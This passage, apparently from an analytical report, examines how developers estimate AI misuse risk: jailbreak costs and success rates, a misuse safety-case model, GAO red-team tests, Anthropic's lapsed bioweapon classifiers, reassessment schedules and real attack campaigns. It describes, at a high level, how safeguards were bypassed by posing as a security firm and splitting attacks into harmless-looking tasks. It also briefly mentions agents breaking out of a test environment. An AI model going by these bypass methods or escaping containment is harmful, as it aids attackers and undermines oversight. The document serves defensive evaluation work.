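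OpenAI has suggested setting capability limits mainly by a much more general measure, perplexity, together with other evaluations. Its proposal, reported on 1 December 2026, called for shared limits, with companies showing that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options.

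Perplexity can keep falling after a model has passed every exam, but it has serious weaknesses as a threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Two models could also predict ordinary text equally well even if only one had GPT-6 Cyber's training in finding software flaws, so a developer assessing misuse risk would still need to test for that ability directly.

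## Testing safeguards and estimating the risk that remains

When a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to help an attacker, it has to argue that its safeguards will keep attackers from getting that help. Shah and colleagues call the first argument an inability safety case and the second a control safety case. A control case is harder to support because a test of safeguards has to account for people who are trying to defeat them, while a capability test measures only what the model can do.

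The developer also has to work out how much risk is left. In the invented four-step attack, 20 attempts a year led to 200 expected deaths without AI and 600 when an AI system helped every attacker. Suppose safeguards now deny the help to 80% of the attackers. Sixteen of them go back to a 0.001 chance of success, and the other four keep their chance of 0.003:

(16 × 0.001 + 4 × 0.003) × 10,000 = 280 expected deaths a year

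The safeguards have cut the deaths that the system adds from 400 to 80.

This calculation assumes that the four who get through are average attackers. They are probably more skilled or determined than the rest, since they beat the safeguards. If they would have accounted for half of all successes without the safeguards, the total would be 400 deaths. The calculation also assumes that the other 16 can't get the same help from another company's model.

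In practice, most safeguards make harmful help slower or more expensive to get but rarely block it completely, so the attacker decides whether to continue. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic has argued that no company can currently make a model that resists every bypass, so it tries to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive. Testers therefore mostly measure how much effort it takes to get harmful help.

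### What a bypass costs

A jailbreak is a way around an AI system's safeguards. One that works for only a single question is of limited use to an attacker who needs answers to fifty. A universal jailbreak works for almost any question, so the attacker has to find only one.

Developers hire specialists to look for jailbreaks, and some also let governments test their systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing testing by the American and British government institutes. Developers also offer bounties to anyone who reports a working jailbreak. Bounties can reach people the developer would never have thought to hire. But an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists, because someone who has one may prefer to use it or sell it for more.

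FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, measured the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. Its researchers combined more than 60 public techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, 1,000 of them assembled at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one on those models at more than $14,200. In Grok's weakest area, finding one cost only $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

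The gap between the models is large enough to be convincing, since all four faced the same tests. The $14,200 figure is less reliable because it is a lower limit only for this search, and someone who invented a new technique might spend much less. FAR.AI presents its tests as a minimum standard that a model can meet without being secure.

A count of jailbreaks also doesn't show how much each one helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives each jailbreak four grades from 0 to 3, for how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first grade matters most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond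 existing tools can't rate as serious, however easy it is to find. The scale's baseline changes over time, though, so the same jailbreak could get a lower grade in 2028 than in 2026.

### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its researchers collect attacks from public contests and use them to ask models for help with chemical or biological weapons, either in one message or over a longer conversation. The first column of figures in the table comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and covers three models that Google DeepMind and OpenAI released in November 2026. The other two columns extend those results to repeated attempts, on the assumption that attempts are independent.

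| Model and type of weapon | One attempt | Five attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 14% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 11% | 69% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 15% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 27% | 96% |

In the first row, each attempt fails 98.6% of the time. The chance that fifty in a row fail is 0.986^50, or about 49%, so the chance of at least one success is about 51%. If the developer bans the attacker after five attempts, that chance falls to about 7%. The lower figure depends on the developer noticing the failed attempts and keeping the attacker out. Someone who can open ten accounts has fifty attempts again. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application was back within days of Anthropic's ban.

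Assuming that attempts are independent could overstate or understate the risk. If a few attacks always work and the rest never do, an attacker who repeats a useless one fifty times will fail every time. But attackers can also learn from each refusal. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the fiftieth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first.

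Gray Swan's November contest suggests that the attacker's skill matters a great deal. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 157,308, or 2.8%, broke a model's safeguards. If every message had the same chance, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages. Even so, the successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, as you would expect if people who find something that works keep using it. An average success rate therefore probably overstates the danger from a typical user and understates it from an expert.

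A harmful plan may also require more than one harmful answer. If an attacker needs 20 answers that the system should refuse, each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, and no method carries over from one question to the next, getting all 20 would take about 1,400 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak, it might take little more than 20. The attacker would still have to carry out the plan, which in biology means doing the laboratory work that most of the volunteers failed to complete.

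### From effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn results like these into expected harm, which Shah and colleagues had left open. In its example, a developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that the expected harm its system adds stays below a fixed threshold. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

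First, the developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after a given number of hours. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for one as useful as the helpful-only model's. The testers can take the requests in any order and use any resource a novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. The developer pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer the system to pass.

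The developer tests bans separately, since a tester who kept losing accounts would produce little data. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds hours to their total each time they would have been banned. A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

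The next step is to estimate how many attackers this effort would deter. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

This is the earlier formula for expected harm, with *a* attempts a year and harm *D* per success. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, where *p(t)* is the chance for someone who puts in an amount of time *t* and *f(t)* describes how long different attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates the risk once for a world without the system and once for the system with its safeguards, and the difference is the risk that the system adds. (The formula printed in the paper for the first case uses the success curve for the system without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

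The model assumes that safeguards change *p(t)* by adding time to each request a novice sends, without changing the requests themselves. The size of this delay comes from the red team's results. A novice can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes longer, and some novices will give up before then.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, 100 people begin an attack each year. Fifty of them give up after 4 weeks, 30 after 12 weeks and 20 after 26 weeks. Anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of success.

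| Situation | Weeks needed | People who last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| AI without safeguards | 10 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Safeguards add 8 weeks | 18 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards add 20 weeks | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The first eight weeks of extra effort remove 60% of the risk, but they would remove none of it if all 50 people who last beyond 10 weeks were willing to continue for 26 weeks. The result depends heavily on attackers' patience, which the developer can't measure and has to ask experts about.

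### Keeping the estimate current

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer continues red-teaming for as long as the system is available, because jailbreaks spread after release, and feeds the results into the model that estimates risk. If the estimate is on track to reach the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is soon enough, the researchers simulated the worst case, in which somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working overnight. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the novices still had months of work to do. The researchers say the one-month limit is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the numbers they put in. They also assume the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, although a widely publicised one might.

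Safeguards can also change without any attack, so a red-team result from last month may describe safeguards that are no longer in place. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biological refusal test vary from day to day, which the organisation takes as evidence that developers keep adjusting their systems.

Finally, the developer presents its evidence as a safety case. It has to show that the attack it studied is the only way the system adds serious risk, that its tests and calculations err on the side of caution, that it will respond within the month, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

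### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues' model rests on six assumptions:

1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The system affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to a system without safeguards.
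6. Attackers send a fixed number of requests a day and wouldn't benefit much from sending more.

The researchers admit that some of these assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error exaggerates the risk. This is easy for the second assumption. If AI might draw in ten more attackers, the developer can include them from the start.

The third is less of a problem than it looks. If the average chance of success is right, the expected number of deaths is the same whether or not the attempts are linked. But links make several disasters at once more likely, because a single published jailbreak could help twenty attackers in the same month.

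The fifth assumption is harder to make conservative. An attacker can send the harmless-looking requests to a well-guarded system and the rest to a weaker one. FAR.AI's results suggest the second part could cost less than $60. The attacker would then need less time than the red team spent. Letting testers start with the easiest requests helps a little but doesn't account for answers from elsewhere.

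The first and sixth assumptions fail for cyberattacks. An attack can take only hours, so a developer that took a month to respond would be too late, and a person who directs many AI agents at once benefits from every extra request. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open question and say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The approach suits a novice's slow biological project much better.

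Even there, the evidence for many of the claims is "expert assessment", and the researchers describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Some of the evidence is also dated. The safety case's argument that the model will behave in use as it did in testing relies partly on the claim that the model can't cause large-scale harm on its own. That claim was reasonable in May 2025, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer would need new evidence for it.

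Clymer and colleagues warn that if a developer responded to this uncertainty by making every input pessimistic, the model would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The model is probably more useful for deciding what to study next. In the invented example, better evidence about how long people persist would improve the estimate more than another month of red-teaming.

### Four attack plans in under twelve hours each

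FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes how the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested AI safeguards. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get attack plans from the four systems without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two of the systems to a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each system once. The GAO released the results on 18 November but did not release the prompts or say which system had produced which plan.

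Safeguards on all four systems intervened at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got around them every time and obtained usable information from each system in less than 12 hours. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators checked what they could with research, surveillance and experts, including a bomb squad commander. The GAO judged the plans largely viable, though they contained errors such as inaccurate maps and a proposed date with no scheduled event.

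Anthropic objected that there were too few tests for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Still, all four attempts succeeded, which would happen only one time in 16 if safeguards like these stopped half of all such efforts. Clymer and colleagues count only attackers who will spend at least two weeks, and a 12-hour delay would deter hardly any of them.

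The tests show that the safeguards failed, but they are much weaker evidence about uplift, or how much an attacker would gain from that failure. The investigators filled out the plans with outside sources and their own experience, and they had no comparison group that used only the internet. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether AI had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary search. The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

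The GAO's results also don't contradict FAR.AI's finding that two models had no universal jailbreaks. The GAO tested earlier versions, and its investigators needed only one plan from each system, whereas FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in an area. A model can resist every reusable attack in a large automated search and still fail against a patient person with a single goal.

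All four companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the answers on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. The GAO's report includes no independent verification of this result. Rerunning old requests is also an easy test, because a real attacker who was refused would try something else.

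One company suspended an investigator's account only after the test had ended. In the calculation with Gray Swan's figures, a ban after the fifth attempt cut the attacker's chance of success from 51% to 7%. But a ban imposed after the attacker has the plan doesn't reduce that chance, though it may still help the police.

### Where the safeguard was not running

Red teams and bounties measure how strong a safeguard is where it runs. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters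 off* (2026).

A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and without logging, no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic had left the vetting of contractors to outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even an attacker seeking known biological or chemical weapons. The company acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

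Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors and other users of the platforms had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a few that might have been dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public.

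That is probably right, since most of the conversations were short and a serious project would take many. But staff left most of those conversations unread because they seemed to be red-teaming, which Anthropic thought an attacker could have used as cover. Even with no problems found in a random sample of 30, nearly one in ten of the rest could be a problem. The review would also miss anything that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

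The gap also led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk estimate. In February 2026, with the classifiers still off, it had rated the risk from its models in this category as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low", a correction that rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The February assessment hadn't considered the feedback platforms. Better red-teaming of the public product would not have revealed the gap, because the classifiers there were working. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that it had other unknown gaps of this kind.

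In the invented example, the safeguards denied help to 80% of attackers. If a tenth of the attackers could reach the model by a route with no safeguards, the share denied would fall to 72% and expected deaths would rise from 280 to 312. This assumes attackers find that route by chance. If they all learned about it and could use it, expected deaths would go back to 600, however well the safeguards had done in testing.

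An assessor has to check whether a safeguard covers every route to the model, as well as how strong it is. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report on safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model. Those reports should also cover internal and contractor access. A developer can then test each route by sending a harmless message that should trigger the classifier, and confirming that the classifier blocks it and that reviewers receive a record.

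## When to assess again, and on what evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk rating was already wrong when the company published it, because nobody had noticed that the classifiers were switched off on the contractors' platforms. Even a correct assessment goes out of date as models, safeguards and attackers change. How long a developer relies on an outdated assessment depends on when it assesses again and what prompts it to do so.

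### What "continuous" assessment means

Safety policies often call for continuous assessment, which in practice means a full assessment at fixed dates, further ones after particular events, and monitoring in between. No company reruns every test every day, and the large laboratory trial in biology alone took four people more than a year.

Assessing models on fixed dates catches small changes that add up, as in the earlier example of six releases that were not alarming individually but together nearly tripled an attacker's chance of success. Assessments triggered by events cover large changes that can't wait until the next fixed date. If a developer assesses its models only every six months and large changes come at random times, each will go unassessed for three months on average.

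Monitoring can reveal problems that tests weren't designed to find, such as a new jailbreak spreading among users. In its February report, Anthropic planned to monitor continuously for new universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows assessment throughout a model's life, using evidence from monitoring after release and incident investigations.

Automated tests are quick enough to run after every update, and a developer can use the results to decide when it needs slower ones, but it has to allow for chance. If a model gets 40% on a set of 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a rise to 45% may not mean the model has improved. Starting a full assessment after every such rise would waste much of the developer's experts' time, but waiting for a 20-point rise could mean missing a real change for months.

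Automation also makes it tempting to cut the slower work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on preparedness at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That may be true of question sets and hacking tasks, which a program can grade, but it is harder to believe of trials with people, because these can go only as fast as the participants work.

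### Changes that call for a new assessment

A change calls for a new assessment when it undermines something the last one relied on. The developer doesn't always have to repeat everything.

**More training** can add abilities, weaken refusals or do both, as happened with GPT-6 Cyber, so the developer has to test capability and safeguards again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is adding stronger safeguards when it scales up post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The developer should compare the new model with the last one it fully assessed, so that small gains don't build up unnoticed.

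**New tools** change what a system can do even if the model stays the same. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that, under the framework's European provisions, OpenAI has to make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. Which tools matter depends on the threat. A link to a company that sells synthetic DNA might help someone who wants to make a pathogen, but a link to a restaurant booking service would not.

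**Better elicitation** means that somebody has found a way to get more out of a model, so its old test results are now too low. This is easy to overlook because neither the model nor the product has changed. The developer has to retest older models that are still on sale, as well as the newest one. Cheaper computing has a similar effect. In the earlier example, an attacker who could pay for 20 attempts had a 64% chance of at least one success. If the price of computing halved, the same money would buy 40 attempts and the chance would rise to 87%.

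**A weakened safeguard** leaves the capability results intact but raises the remaining risk. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a second lapse besides the one on the contractors' platforms. It reports that Anthropic learned in April 2026 that several contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks. A novice would need months to make a pathogen, but two weeks is plenty of time for an expert to get answers to the few questions holding her up, so a lapse can't be dismissed just because it was short.

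**A rival's release** changes the baseline and may give attackers a less guarded system to combine with the developer's own. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions matter because this trigger, unlike the others, can lead a developer to relax its safeguards.

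**An incident** can show that an assumption was false. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI was wrong to assume an isolated test environment would contain its agents. In August 2026, OpenAI said that this incident and the early evidence about Astra had made its work on safeguards more urgent. Blockport describes the company's general process for handling incidents, in which staff, users or automated monitoring report a problem and a response team works out its cause, scope and impact. The cause determines how much the developer has to reassess. If a wrong setting switched off a filter on one platform, for example, the developer should check every other platform that uses the same setting.

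### Leaving time to prepare

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. If the developer starts work on the safeguards only when a model reaches that threshold, it will have to hold the model back for months or release it without the safeguards. The developer can avoid this by starting when a model reaches a lower level of ability, which serves as an alarm. The gap between the alarm and the threshold is the safety buffer.

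The width of the buffer depends on how fast the ability grows. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. If safeguards take six months to prepare, the length of task grows in that time by a factor of 1.7 at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one. To have the safeguards ready when models reach a 16-hour threshold, the alarm would have to be set at about 9.5 hours at the slower rate and 6.6 hours at the faster one.

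This assumes that the developer notices at once when a model reaches the alarm. If the developer tests only every six months, a model could pass the alarm the day after a test, and the developer would not start work for another six months. The next table adds the longest possible wait to the six months of preparation.

| How often the developer tests | Longest time until safeguards are ready | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
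|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Every 3 months | 9 months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| Every 6 months | 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

In the last row, at the faster rate, the alarm would have to be at 2.7 hours. A developer that tests more often can therefore set a much narrower buffer. It can also narrow the buffer by preparing safeguards faster. If preparation took two months instead of six and the developer tested continuously, the alarm could be at about 12 hours even at the faster rate.

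Underestimating the growth rate makes the buffer too small. A developer that relied on the eight-month doubling time would set its alarm at 9.5 hours. If ability actually doubled every 4.7 months, its models would reach 16 hours three and a half months after the alarm, two and a half months before the safeguards were ready. Models released since February have exceeded both of the institute's trends, so even 4.7 months may be too long an estimate. If the doubling time were three months, ability would grow fourfold while the developer prepared its safeguards, and the alarm would have to be set at four hours.

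Task length is also only a rough measure of danger. A model that completes tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily help an attacker twice as much, since the attack may depend on a step the tests don't cover. The calculation is useful for deciding when to start work on safeguards, but much less useful for estimating how many attacks a more capable model would lead to.

### If abilities jump

A buffer works only if abilities rise without large jumps. Shah and colleagues state this assumption in their paper on AGI safety, where they expect abilities to improve gradually as developers add computing power and research effort. They don't assume that progress will be gradual over time, because effort could grow very quickly, especially if AI does more of the research. A developer that accepts their view should schedule tests according to how much computing power and research effort it has added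 since the last test, as well as how much time has passed.

Now suppose one training run takes the developer in the example from a model that can do 5-hour tasks to one that can do 20-hour tasks. The alarm at 6.6 hours comes too late, because the new model passes both the alarm and the threshold between two tests. Much of what the developer learned from watching people use the weaker model no longer applies, since they couldn't have misused it in the new ways. The old tests may also be too easy to show how far the new model is beyond the threshold.

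The developer can still hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. That works for a threat that depends on public release, but less well if someone could steal the parameters or if the model is dangerous to train and test, as OpenAI's rules for its Critical level assume. The developer can make such surprises less likely by testing several versions of a model during one training run, so that each version is closer to the last one tested.

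Some apparent jumps in capability come from how testers measure it. As in the earlier example of a 32-step attack, a tester who counts only completed attacks can mistake steady progress for a sudden leap. The leap is real for an attacker, though, because only a completed attack is useful.

Elicitation can also cause a jump. A buffer of 2.4 times is too small to cover a technique like those that raised performance on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. This is a reason to test with the best tools available, but testers can't use a technique nobody has thought of. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its argument about misalignment. That possibility also limits any argument about misuse that relies on a buffer.

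### How the schedules compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied new assessments to computing power and time, but the 2026 version relies on regular Risk Reports instead. In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review at each stage from training to release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires the developers that sign it to make updates.

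| Policy | Fixed dates | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | When six months of further training and elicitation work have accumulated | Fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, and some internal models |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | None in the stage reviews | Each move from research to internal use to outside use |
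| EU code | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Any change that materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress were twice as fast, as the example also supposes, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in under four months. The compute trigger therefore brought assessments closer together as progress accelerated, which a fixed date can't do.

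Under the current policy, the faster progress counts only if it produces a model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable". This test is more flexible than a fourfold rise and can cover abilities that compute doesn't predict, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Each model in a series could fall short of "significantly", especially if Anthropic published an analysis of each one's risks and then compared the next model with it. The regular reports would still cover these models.

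Anthropic has published two Risk Reports so far, in February and August 2026. The August report came out on the 14th and covers the period up to 15 July, which just meets the policy's 30-day limit on that gap. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish the next report, the latest evidence in the August report will be about seven months old by then.

The assessment Anthropic published with Mythos 5 in June shows how much can change between reports. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give well-resourced groups uplift in making new chemical and biological weapons. In June, it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below its threshold for new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A company that published only twice a year would not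 have updated its February judgement until August.

Anthropic also changed that threshold between the two reports. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, it used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and it now covers only models that can functionally replace scarce human experts. The June finding sounds closer to the old wording than to the new one. The new wording may well be better, but readers can't tell how much the risk has changed unless they know how a model rates under both.

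Anthropic's rule for internal models doesn't fully cover misuse. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, but a new ability to help with biological weapons doesn't trigger this requirement. This exclusion would be reasonable if only trusted staff could use an unreleased model, but the two lapses with contractors show that people can reach a company's models by routes other than a public release.

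OpenAI's reviews cover this period more directly. In the research stage, its models train and run in isolated environments with no live internet access. In the next stage, OpenAI's employees use them for practical work, and in the last, people outside the company can use them. Each move gives more people access and usually gives the model more tools, so a result from one stage may not hold at the next. A model that couldn't search the web during training might be much better at planning an attack once it can. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and who can use it. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the answer.

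OpenAI changes its protections as access to a model changes. During training, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments, to keep testing whether the isolation works. Later, it relies more on the model's own training and on controls in the product. Much of this concerns models that act on their own, and a review that finds a model obedient is little evidence of what it would do for a malicious user.

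The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also supports earlier assessment. It argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially as risks now appear during development. A review only before release would come too late for those risks. OpenAI's stages end with release, but a model can stay on sale for a year or more while jailbreaks spread and tools improve, so something else has to prompt a new assessment after release.

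The EU code ties updates to the developer's own argument that its model is safe. If a developer has told the regulator that its model is safe because nobody can get past its filters, and somebody does, the developer has to revise the argument. If it plans a change to the model that would undermine the argument, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the change. The weakness is that the developer is usually the first to know that its argument has failed, and may be slow to admit it. The six-month limit caps that delay.

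These schedules help little if the safeguards aren't ready when an assessment calls for them. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safeguards over the coming months and years. If Anthropic meets them, it will have less to prepare when a model nears a threshold and could manage with a narrower buffer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, so narrowing the buffer before the safeguards exist would be unwise.

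### What real misuse adds to the tests

Tests show what a model could do for an attacker, while cases of real misuse show who is trying, what they want, what they build around the model and how far they get against real defences.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions in each attack. The group got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

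In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to people acting alone. It also noted that anyone can download software that does much of what the espionage group had to build. These findings make it hard for an assessor to keep treating this as a threat only from states, which have the money and staff to build such a system.

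The report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes misuse in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) reports five cases that could support biological weapons development, among them the chikungunya research, and six that involved software for conventional weapons such as missiles and armed drones.

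Anthropic investigated several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer whose staff reviewed suspicious conversations the next morning would have been too late to stop it. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

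The report is weaker evidence about uplift. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its judgement deserves some weight because it knows a lot about how the attackers worked, but nobody can test this by rerunning the campaigns without AI. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these cases, and some of its members might have managed without much help from AI.

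### How a case can change a threat model

Murray and colleagues left attacks by amateurs on critical infrastructure out of their threat models. If lone individuals can now run campaigns against many victims at once, assessors have to recheck such exclusions. Anthropic says investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. This also affects the baseline, because attacks in past records were often sorted by type of attacker using such inferences.

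In another case from the report, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to watch for signs that security products had detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Most risk models treat staying hidden as a step that an attacker either passes or fails, but this group could fail and try again.

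Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders take four weeks to detect a new version of the software, and a human team needs two weeks to replace it. The attacker then has a working version four weeks out of every six, or 67% of the time. If AI makes the replacement in one day, the figure rises to 97%. Faster detection also achieves less against an attacker with AI. If defenders detect each version in one week instead of four, the human team's figure falls from 67% to 33%, but the AI-assisted attacker's falls only from 97% to 88%. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, at least in theory. An assessor who had counted on better detection to limit the harm would need to lower their estimate of how much it helps, or look for defences that don't depend on recognising known software.

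In the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers also stole keys to AI services from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Few threat models include this route. Checking customers' identities doesn't prevent it, because the key belongs to a real company that has passed the checks, and the company's long record of innocent use makes the account look safer. A developer that adds this route to its threat model would want to test whether its monitoring detects a sudden change in how an established customer's account behaves.

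One successful attack is enough to show that the attack is possible, but not to estimate its chance of success for a risk model. Most failed attempts are missing from the record, so a single success could come from two attempts or two thousand.

### Why detected cases don't give the rate of misuse

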